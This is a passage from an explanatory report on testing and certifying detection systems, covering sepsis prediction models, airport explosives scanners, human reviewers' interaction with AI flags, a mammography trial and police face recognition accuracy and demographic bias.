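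Performance also varied by location. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results on 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65, with 99.7% of the variation between results due to real differences rather than chance. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

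Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own records, and reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. This time an outside test agreed. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 encounters in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The new version beat the old one at every site. The researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases:

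| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

No single threshold would have suited all four sites, partly because each had retrained the model. The two weakest results came from specialist university hospitals, where sepsis was more common and more often began after admission.

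The researchers also left patients out of the 60% sensitivity if they developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't give a reliable score that early without one. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity to 42%. Hospitals differ in how quickly they run blood counts, so the same software effectively has different inputs at different hospitals.

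The link with prevalence also appears within a single hospital group. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version, without local retraining, at three hospitals near Boston. They used one threshold for everyone:

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
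| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 9% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32% | 14% |

Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, yet a smaller share of the oldest group's alerts were correct. At the youngest group's error rates, about 76% of the oldest group's alerts would have been correct. The youngest group included only 54 cases of sepsis, so the sensitivity estimate for that group is uncertain, but chance can't explain a fortyfold difference in false alarms.

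People's responses to the alerts can also change the results. In the study of four health systems, a patient counted as infected only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders and so make its own prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived. This is some reassurance, but the old version had already been prompting staff. Hospitals also mute repeat alerts to protect staff from overload. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing, because early false alarms had muted the alerts closer to the onset of sepsis.

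By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

### Four checks

The first check is a local trial before anyone relies on the system. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, retrained Epic's second version on their Boston-area group's records and ran it silently for more than five months on 198,494 hospital encounters. Clinicians never saw the scores, so the scores could not influence the labels. The results depended on the definition of sepsis. Under Epic's training definition, 2.9% of encounters were targets and the AUC was 0.89. The figures were 1.2% and 0.94 under Medicare's quality-reporting definition, and 2.0% and 0.85 under the public health agency's. A hospital should therefore use the definition in the certificate, or it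 will be testing a different claim. A silent trial can't show how staff will react to alerts, or what next year's patients will be like.

After installation, the quickest check is to compare incoming cases with those in the certification test. Software can do this without labels by tracking the patients' ages, the camera settings, missing measurements and the share of cases flagged. But harmless changes will set off warnings, and serious ones may not. If the example system at site C began to miss half the targets it used to catch, the number of flags per 100,000 cases would drop by only four or five, far less than it varies by chance.

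The same input can also mean different things in different settings. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that, within one hospital, 95.1% of the clinical variables studied had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Some of that difference may be due to how many patients each unit had. Lactate, a blood measurement, was the only variable with a consistent association across all nine services. The machine-learning models held up better than scores with fixed rules.

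The third check is to label a sample of outcomes, including unflagged cases. Reviewers at Michigan who looked only at alerts would have seen that 12% were right and learned nothing about the 1,709 misses. A random sample of 1,000 stays without an alert would have contained about 54 patients with sepsis. At site B, a sample of the same size would contain one missed target, so checking sensitivity there requires far more labels. Labels can also arrive late, and the alerts may have affected them.

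The last step is to decide in advance what result will suspend the certificate, because people who depend on a system can always find a reason to wait for more data. The sample certificate lapses if either error rate is above its limit in a yearly check, but this rule works badly in a small sample. If the check includes 100 targets and the limit on misses is 12%, a system with the expected miss rate of 10% would fail about one year in five, and one that had slipped to 14% would pass about a third of the time. A better rule for that sample is to suspend at 17 misses or more. An unchanged system would then fail about 2% of the time, and one whose miss rate had doubled to 20% would fail 81% of the time. Smaller declines would usually go undetected, as would a failure confined to one small group of patients.

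### Checking explosives detectors in airports

The FAA tested one machine of each model in its laboratory, and the certificate covered every later copy. After certifying the first model, InVision's CTX-5000, in 1994, the agency needed a way to tell whether the copies worked, both when new and after years in an airport. It asked for advice, and the National Research Council responded with *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998).

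Inspectors test a walk-through metal detector by carrying a gun through it, since a few guns can represent all guns. Explosives vary too much for that, and most airports forbid them. The Council's panel therefore proposed a second set of standard bags, with harmless materials that imitate explosives on the scanner. The FAA would run these bags through the certified machine in its laboratory, alongside the real explosives, to record a baseline. It would then run the same bags through each new machine before it ships, and through installed machines at intervals.

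Between those tests, staff would use a single test object with imitation explosives packed among materials like clothes, books and plastic. The National Research Council suggested putting it through the machine at every change of shift, with the machine displaying only "go" or "no-go". Automatic checks of voltages and currents would run all the time. A chapter of the same report, *Tools for Ensuring Operational Performance*, explains that controlling the design isn't enough because no manufacturer can control every important detail of production or predict how every change will affect detection.

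The plan has a statistical weakness. An installed machine would pass unless it did significantly worse than the baseline, so a smaller test is easier to pass. The panel gave 430 bags as an example, a fifth of the number in the laboratory set, which makes the margin of error about 2.2 times as large. Suppose half the bags contain imitation explosives and a machine's detection rate has fallen from 90% to 85%. It would pass about half the time with 430 bags, but only about 3% of the time with the full-sized set. The FAA could avoid this by requiring evidence that each machine was no more than a stated amount below the baseline.

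As in the laboratory test, standard bags can't reveal a change in passengers' luggage, so airports would also have to count alarms on real bags.

If a machine fails, the panel would have the FAA and the manufacturer find the cause and decide whether other machines of that version share it. If they can't find or correct the cause, the machine leaves service. If several machines of one version fail in this way, the whole version loses its certificate.

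### Keeping a certificate when the system changes

The same panel sorted changes to a machine into those likely to affect performance, those that might, and those unlikely to. The FAA, the manufacturer and the airlines would have to agree on any change in the first group, including a plan for retesting. The manufacturer would sort the changes, subject to an outside audit. Because small changes can add up, the panel also wanted periodic tests of their combined effect. Retraining machine-learning software belongs in the first group.

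American medical device law had no easy way to handle frequent retraining. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Changes generally require a new filing. In 2019 the agency proposed the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer states beforehand which changes it will make and how it will assess the result. Congress authorised these plans in 2022. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without filing again.

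The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices has been final since August 2025, though it is not binding. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also explains which modifications still need a new submission. The broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. The agency issued it on 7 January 2025, with a section on monitoring performance. It was a second-tier priority in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027.

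A change plan for the sample certificate might let the vendor replace version 4.2 with any retrained version that meets the same two limits on fresh cases. The limits must stay fixed, because if each version only had to come within one percentage point of the last, ten updates could lower sensitivity by ten points. The plan also has to count the vendor's attempts, because every retrained version the vendor submits is another chance to pass by luck.

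These plans cover changes that the manufacturer makes, but they don't provide a way to detect that the patients have changed. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in actual use, and Congress has told it to report whether it needs new powers to oversee that.

### Conditions nobody foresaw

Van Calster and colleagues titled a 2023 paper *There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model*. A sceptic could say the same of certificates, because any test uses cases that someone thought to collect, and the next site or year may bring others. The Council's panel similarly described the threats to aviation as "unknowable and changing".

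The usual reply is that a certificate can state the conditions it covers, and the certifier can withdraw it when they no longer hold, as happens with other equipment. That answers the sceptic as long as someone notices that the conditions no longer hold, has the authority to act, and does so before the harm becomes unacceptable. The Michigan results on Epic's first model took three years to appear. Four years after that, more than 100 organisations were still using the model, because each could decide for itself whether to keep using it.

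How soon staff notice that a system has begun to miss more targets depends on the base rate. Suppose the example system starts to miss half of all targets, and each site handles 100,000 cases a year. Staff at site B would confirm about 42 targets a month instead of 75, and would probably notice within a month. Staff at site C would confirm about five a year instead of nine, but even if nothing were wrong, they would confirm five or fewer in about one year in nine. Site C's managers would have to plant test targets, as the panel proposed for airports, but planted targets represent only the kinds that the testers already know.

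An attacker has a strong reason to choose a different kind of explosive. The first sign of failure may then be an explosion, and withdrawing the certificate afterwards would not help the people on that flight. So the sceptic is right about new kinds of target where each miss is catastrophic. A certifier can still list the explosives that the machine detects, but an airport that relies on the machine alone has no protection against the rest.

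## Testing the system together with the people who act on it

At most sites a person checks a flag before anyone acts on it. A guard opens the bag, or a radiologist looks again at the scan. The certificate's error limits cover only the software, but passengers and patients are affected by the combined errors of the software and the reviewer. The combined error rates can be higher or lower than the software's own, and testing the software alone doesn't show which.

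### Two checks in a row

At site B the example system flags 900 targets and 990 non-targets in every 100,000 cases. If a reviewer confirms every target and dismisses half the false alarms, 900 targets and 495 non-targets remain, and the PPV rises from 48% to 65%. Halving the false alarms doubles the odds that a remaining flag is a target, whatever the base rate. The same reviewer would raise the PPV from 96% to 98% at site A, and from 0.9% to 1.8% at site C.

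Real reviewers dismiss some targets too, so the full rule is

odds after review = odds after a flag × (share of flagged targets confirmed ÷ share of false alarms confirmed)

The fraction in brackets is the reviewer's likelihood ratio, measured on cases the system has flagged. Using a ratio measured on ordinary cases can give the wrong PPV. Suppose a reviewer working alone at site B would flag 90% of targets and 10% of non-targets, a ratio of 9. Multiplying this by the system's ratio of 90 would give 810, and a PPV of 89%.

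That multiplication is valid only if her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. But the non-targets that reach her are the ones that fooled the system, and many of them will look like targets to her as well. Suppose she confirms half of them instead of a tenth. The targets that reach her are also the clearer ones, so say she confirms 95% of those:

| At site B | Targets confirmed | False alarms confirmed | PPV | Sensitivity |
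|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 900 | 990 | 48% | 90% |
| With reviewer, unrelated errors | 810 | 99 | 89% | 81% |
| With reviewer, shared errors | 855 | 495 | 63% | 85.5% |

The reviewer's own rates over all of site B's cases are 90% and 10% in both of the last two rows, so testing her separately would not show which row applies. She also cannot recover the 100 targets that the system never flagged.

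A small overlap in errors is enough to do this damage. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of a sheep disease, gives the share of non-targets that two tests both flag as the product of their false positive rates plus a covariance, which measures how far their errors coincide. Here the product is 0.1% and the actual share is 0.5%. Because false alarms are rare, this fivefold increase requires a correlation of only 0.13, on a scale where 1 means identical errors.

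Two real tests can share many more false alarms than they would if their errors were unrelated. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give counts for 1,309 patients who had the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. A positive result on either test had a likelihood ratio of about 9, so two positive results would have a ratio of about 85 if the errors were unrelated. The ratio calculated from the counts is 16.5, because 63 of the 129 healthy patients with a false alarm on the first test had another on the second, compared with about 11 expected from unrelated errors. Only ten of the patients had cancer, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the excess of repeated false alarms is clear. A person who reviews a machine's flag is a different test from the machine, but she often looks at the same image, so their errors may also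 be related.

### Rare targets are easier to miss

People also judge differently when targets are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

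In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, under fictitious names, into a hospital's ordinary screening workload. With these added, about one case in a hundred had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. They also raised more false alarms in the laboratory (27% against 20%), though that difference could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Still, seven of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

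*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers moved their criterion a long way towards "nothing there", but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. The shift was larger when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right. Few screeners get such prompt feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts. Few of the experiments tested a prevalence below 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes one study that did, in which players of a search game found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

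When a reviewer sees only flagged cases, the prevalence of targets among them equals the system's PPV. That is about half at site B and about one in a hundred at site C, the two prevalences tested in the 2005 experiment. If reviewers missed targets at the rates found in that experiment, they would dismiss 7% of flagged targets at site B and 30% at site C. The sensitivity of the system and reviewer together would then be 84% at site B and 63% at site C, although the software's error rates are the same at both. The label shift assumption can therefore hold for the software but fail for the team, and error rates certified for the team may not carry over to a site with a different base rate.

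### How the machine's advice changes the reviewer

Reviewers who see the system's answer tend to repeat its mistakes. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists rated mammograms shown with AI suggestions, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so 82.3% and 45.5% of the time. If the reviewers' errors were independent of the system's, their accuracy would be the same whether the system was right or wrong.

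Some designs reduce the harm done by wrong AI advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians reviewing cases the AI got wrong diagnosed 63% correctly without help and 53% with its advice. When the system withheld its less certain predictions, they scored 62% but made more false negatives. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) asked 152 students to look for simulated cancers in mammograms, with computer messages that were wrong a third of the time. The students relied on the messages too much in every version, but missed fewer cancers when a definite "Cancer Present" appeared only on suspicious images. A certificate for a team therefore has to specify what the reviewer sees on screen, along with the software and the threshold.

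Reviewers can also lose information by giving the AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, hired 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists underweighted the AI and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A certifier makes the same mistake by multiplying likelihood ratios that aren't independent. In theory, according to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), extra information never harms someone who weighs it correctly, but someone who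 ignores how much the AI's information overlaps with their own can decide worse with its help than without it.

The radiologists did improve when they received the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked. This suggests that a reviewer adds most when she has a separate source of evidence. A guard who opens the bag is a far better second check than one who looks at the same scan again. (The standard of truth in the X-ray experiment was the combined opinion of five specialists, so "improve" here means agreeing with them more closely.)

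Repeated advice can change what people expect to find. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 British adults, recruited online, to decide from ten symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants answered, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. Each judged 60 cases with a system trained on equal numbers of each disease and 60 with one whose training cases were 90% dengue. They had read that colds are the most common human disease and that Europe had reported only six locally acquired cases of dengue.

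| | Balanced system | Dengue-heavy system |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 55% | 12% |
| Kept their answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 58% | 75% |

Participants apparently noticed that the second system kept suggesting dengue, and stopped trusting it even when it was right. Its advice still doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced system's advice. As the trials went on, they also chose dengue more often before seeing any advice. With the balanced system, choices of dengue and influenza declined.

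At the outset, participants chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold (odds of 0.63), although they knew dengue was almost absent from Europe. Von Felten and colleagues say this shows little base rate neglect because participants chose dengue less often than a cold, but that interpretation is generous. The participants were not doctors, and the researchers made half of each system's answers wrong, far more than a clinic would tolerate, so the percentages may not apply to working staff. Still, the drift in the participants' own first answers is a reason to be careful with tools whose training data contain far more targets than the site does.

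### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested an AI system together with the radiologists who used it by comparing two complete screening procedures. It randomly assigned 105,934 women who came for breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022 to one of the two. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which was used to decide whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

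To count misses, the researchers used interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that came to light before the next round or within two years. This avoids the bias of checking only flagged cases, since a missed cancer that grows will eventually be diagnosed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results:

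| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether the AI procedure was at most 20% worse on interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial ruled out an increase of a fifth but did not show a decrease. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results showed 44% less screen-reading work and 29% more cancers detected.

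The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening as a success. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the 1.4 extra cancers therefore would not have surfaced within the period. The next screening round would have caught some of them later, at a worse stage, and others might never have caused harm. If the AI group had had the same total number of cancers as the other group, its 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women would imply a sensitivity of about 77%.

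Even so, the trial measures what a hospital would want to know, at the real base rate and with radiologists doing their ordinary work. It does not give the AI's own error rates, so nobody could use it to certify the same software for a clinic with one radiologist or for a country where cancer is much rarer.

### What to certify

Testing the system alone requires the fewest resources. A laboratory can run tens of thousands of cases overnight, repeat the test after every update, and apply the measured error rates to sites with different base rates. But the results are a poor guide to the accuracy of the final decisions if reviewers make the same errors as the system or copy its errors.

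A team test measures the final decision, but it is slow, and its result applies only to the people and screen tested. It also can't be safely enriched with extra targets, because they change how the reviewers behave. Suppose a certifier wants to show that reviewers confirm at least 90% of flagged targets, and their true rate is 95%. About 200 flagged targets, spread over many reviewers, would give an 80% chance of showing this. Site B would flag that many in about 22,000 cases, but site C would need 2.2 million. Planting one extra target among the flags for every real one would only halve those numbers.

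The third option is to require the system to pass without help, as the FAA did for explosives detectors and the FDA for IDx-DR. This protects people against a reviewer who approves every flag, which is also a risk when officers check face matches or people decide whether to use force. It doesn't help when a reviewer dismisses correct flags. The example system alone meets the sample certificate's 12% limit on misses, but with the reviewer who shares its errors, the team misses 14.5% and fails. The requirement would also exclude a tool that is safe only because a competent person checks it, such as one that flags many bags for guards to open.

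Combining a test of the system alone with a test of its reviewers seems best. The system should meet the limit on misses by itself, with room for the targets that reviewers wrongly dismiss, because reviewers who see only flags cannot recover a missed target. If reviewers dismiss 5% of flagged targets, the system must miss no more than 7.4% of targets for the team to stay within 12%. The certifier can then test reviewers on a sample of the system's real flags, in the proportions that the site will see, and credit them only with the false alarms they remove in that test. At a site like C, where no practical test can show how reviewers behave, they should get no credit. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could slip known cases into the workload as a routine audit, which would also check the team after installation.

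### How many flags a person can check

The test should also account for the number of flags, because a reviewer with too many of them will hurry or stop looking. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in medical imaging, describes an approved detector for blood clots in the lung with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Where 3% of scans show a clot, 63% of its flags are false alarms, and the extra checks can overwhelm a department. At five minutes per flag, reviewing the output of the example system in this report would take about 157 hours per 100,000 cases at site B and 84 hours at site C. The time at site C works out to more than nine hours for each target found.

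Suppose the staff at site B have time to review only 1,500 of the 1,890 flags and let the other cases through. If they review flags in order of arrival, they will see about 714 of the 900 flagged targets, and sensitivity will fall to 71% even if they make no mistakes. If they start with the highest scores, they will see about 868 under the bell-curve model. A team's certificate should therefore state the largest number of flags per reviewer that was tested, the order in which staff review them, and what happens to flags that nobody reviews.

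## Police face recognition as a worked case

Police forces use face recognition in three ways. Live systems scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. Retrospective systems compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, with police custody photographs to find similar faces. In operator-initiated recognition, an officer photographs someone with a mobile device and searches for the face at once. Targets are rare in live and retrospective searches. In all three, an officer is supposed to check each result before anyone acts on it.

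### Searching a list of faces

The software turns each face into a string of numbers, compares it with every face on the list and gives each pair a similarity score. A score above the threshold counts as a match. A target here is a person on the list. Testers call sensitivity the true positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for listed people that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for unlisted people that return anyone.

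One search is many comparisons, and each is a chance to go wrong. If a single comparison produces a false match with probability f, and the list has N photographs, then

false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − f)^N

which is close to N × f while that product is small. The expected number of false alerts is therefore roughly the number of faces scanned × N × f, and doubling either the crowd or the list doubles it.

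Police in Western Australia ran a live trial from June to October 2026. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, their cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised nine incorrect alerts. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Unreliable Facial Recognition Technology Will Soon Be Used by Police Nationwide* puts the watchlist at 4,000 photographs. That makes about 5.5 billion comparisons and one false match per 610 million. At that rate, a search of 19 million photographs, about the number in Britain's Police National Database, would return a wrong face roughly 3% of the time.

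Lengthening the list lowers the PPV if the added people are less likely to walk past the camera than those already on it. If they are equally likely to, correct and false alerts grow in the same proportion and the PPV doesn't change. If police in Perth added 36,000 people who live on the other side of the country, false alerts would rise from 9 to about 90 and correct ones would hardly change, so the PPV would fall from 97% to about 76%.

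The formula treats all comparisons as alike, but people of the same sex, age and ethnicity resemble one another more than people picked at random do. A person's risk of a false match therefore depends on who is on the list.

### The National Physical Laboratory's tests

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, asked the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Each volunteer posed for custody-style pictures, ordinary photographs and selfies. The list the software searched contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally among Asian, Black and white women and men.

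The testers ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own custody-style picture on the list and 3,914 with it removed. With no threshold, the right person came top in all but three of the 3,513. But without a threshold every search also returns somebody, including a search for a person who isn't there. The results with a threshold were:

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned, all | Asian | Black | White | Black women |
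|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, and 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 against 0.1% for those over 41. Averages by sex or ethnicity hide the high rate for Black women, because the rate was only 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. The figure for Black women comes from 60 people and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

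Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 reduced the ratio of Black women's false positive rate to white women's from about 100 to 5, but increased the difference between the two rates from 10 percentage points to 57. The difference matters more to the people on the list because it reflects the extra false matches.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false matches but made the software miss people in some groups more often than in others. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers (83% of Black men). At 0.80 it had found about 99% of each group.

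A false match in a retrospective search harms the person whose old custody photograph is returned, because that person may become a suspect. They usually belong to the same group as the person in the submitted picture. The laboratory calculated who would be returned if the submitted pictures matched the mix of people police arrest. Black women would be 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the top candidates at a threshold of 0.70.

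The gap between groups in the share of matches that are right is widest where targets are rare. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that about 98% of Police Scotland's searches produce no match. If only 2% of searches were for someone on the list, then at a threshold of 0.80 and with the laboratory's error rates, 95% of matches for white women would be right, compared with 17% for Black women.

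### What police did next

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that an earlier review by the same laboratory had warned police chiefs about the problem in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

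That fall doesn't show how many true matches the police lost. Police Scotland got 57 leads from 3,813 searches of the database, or 1.5%. At that rate, the roughly 25,000 searches that forces across the country make each month would produce about 375 leads. The higher threshold still left them with 3,500 results a month, down from 14,000, so it could have removed mostly false candidates. But a blurred picture of the right person can also score low, and Police Scotland's rate may not be typical. To justify the reversal, the council needed to count the confirmed leads that the higher threshold had removed.

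The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold is in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police setting. In the laboratory's test, it did so only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, which suggests that the police threshold is in that range. The Home Office describes the bias at that setting as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", which understates a false positive rate of 10% or more for Black women.

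The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier.

The Home Office also bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that every correct match scored at least 3,981 on Idemia's scale and every wrong one at most 3,051, so any threshold in between gave no errors for any group.

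At looser thresholds the gaps reappear. When the overall false positive rate was 2%, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if such a difference isn't statistically significant, and this one wasn't. Like the plan for checking explosives detectors in airports, this rule is flawed because a test with fewer people is easier to pass. A certifier should instead require the upper confidence bound on each group's error rate to be within a set limit.

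By that standard, the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. If each volunteer counts as one independent case, finding no false matches among 401 people rules out only false-match rates above about 0.7%, and finding none among the 60 Black women rules out only rates above about 5%. The real database is also a hundred times larger than the test list. If Black women make up 1% of it, as they do of arrests, it contains about 190,000 photographs of them, compared with 30,000 in the test, and some of the extra faces may score above 3,051.

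A year later the new software was still not in use. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, an announcement of 4 November 2026, the Home Office calls it "highly accurate and without bias" and expects forces to have it from 2027. The laboratory's finding was narrower, since it covered one range of thresholds and one set of good photographs.

### Counting alerts in live deployments

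Live systems search much shorter lists, and police publish the systems' results. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, gives the figures for London's Metropolitan Police, and Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) gives those for Essex. For Essex, the first column counts match attempts.

| | Faces | Alerts | Wrong | PPV | Wrong alerts per million faces |
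|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 96.9% | 6.5 |
| London, 2024–25 | about 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 99.5% | 3 |
| Essex, 2023–25 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 98.4% | 2.6 |

(The number of faces for London follows from the published false positive rate of 0.0003%.)

Western Australia's police advertise a false positive rate of 0.00065%, based on nine errors. Those nine errors made up 3.1% of their alerts, a figure almost 5,000 times larger. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) mentions that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate.

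The low false-alarm rate makes the trial's PPV possible. The 283 correct alerts amount to about one in every 4,900 faces, a base rate close to site C's. If the example system from the earlier sections had scanned the same crowds, it would have raised about 13,800 false alarms, and 2% of its alerts would have been correct.

The base rate also varied within the trial. At the Perth Royal Show the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, so alerts were three to four times rarer than elsewhere. If the false positive rate was the same there, one or two of the 15 alerts would have been false, giving a PPV of about 90%.

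A correct alert means only that the person is on the list. Of the 283 alerts, 122 led to arrests, 146 were for registered sex offenders, whom officers "engaged with", and ten were for people whose welfare concerned officers.

Nobody can work out from the published figures how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), guidance for forces in England and Wales, explains how to test this. Police add officers or staff to a separate watchlist, send them past the cameras and count the alerts. The test is needed because a force that set its threshold so high that it missed half the people it was looking for would still have an excellent PPV.

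### The duty to check for bias

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the main British legal test of this technology when he took South Wales Police to court over its use of live face recognition in Cardiff. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use was unlawful because its policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to send the cameras. The force had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes.

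The court found that the force had breached its duty by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, though there was no clear evidence that it was. The force argued that an officer checked every alert, but the court replied that the duty concerns how a public body reaches its decisions, and that people also misidentify faces.

South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police then commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test their software, made by the Japanese company NEC. Computer Weekly reports that the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups at a threshold of 0.6. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*, Tony Mansfield, a scientist at the laboratory, told MPs that a bias against Black people appeared at lower thresholds, but he believed that police did not use those thresholds.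 Commissioning this test was a reasonable way to meet the duty, since the London figures above come from the tested threshold.

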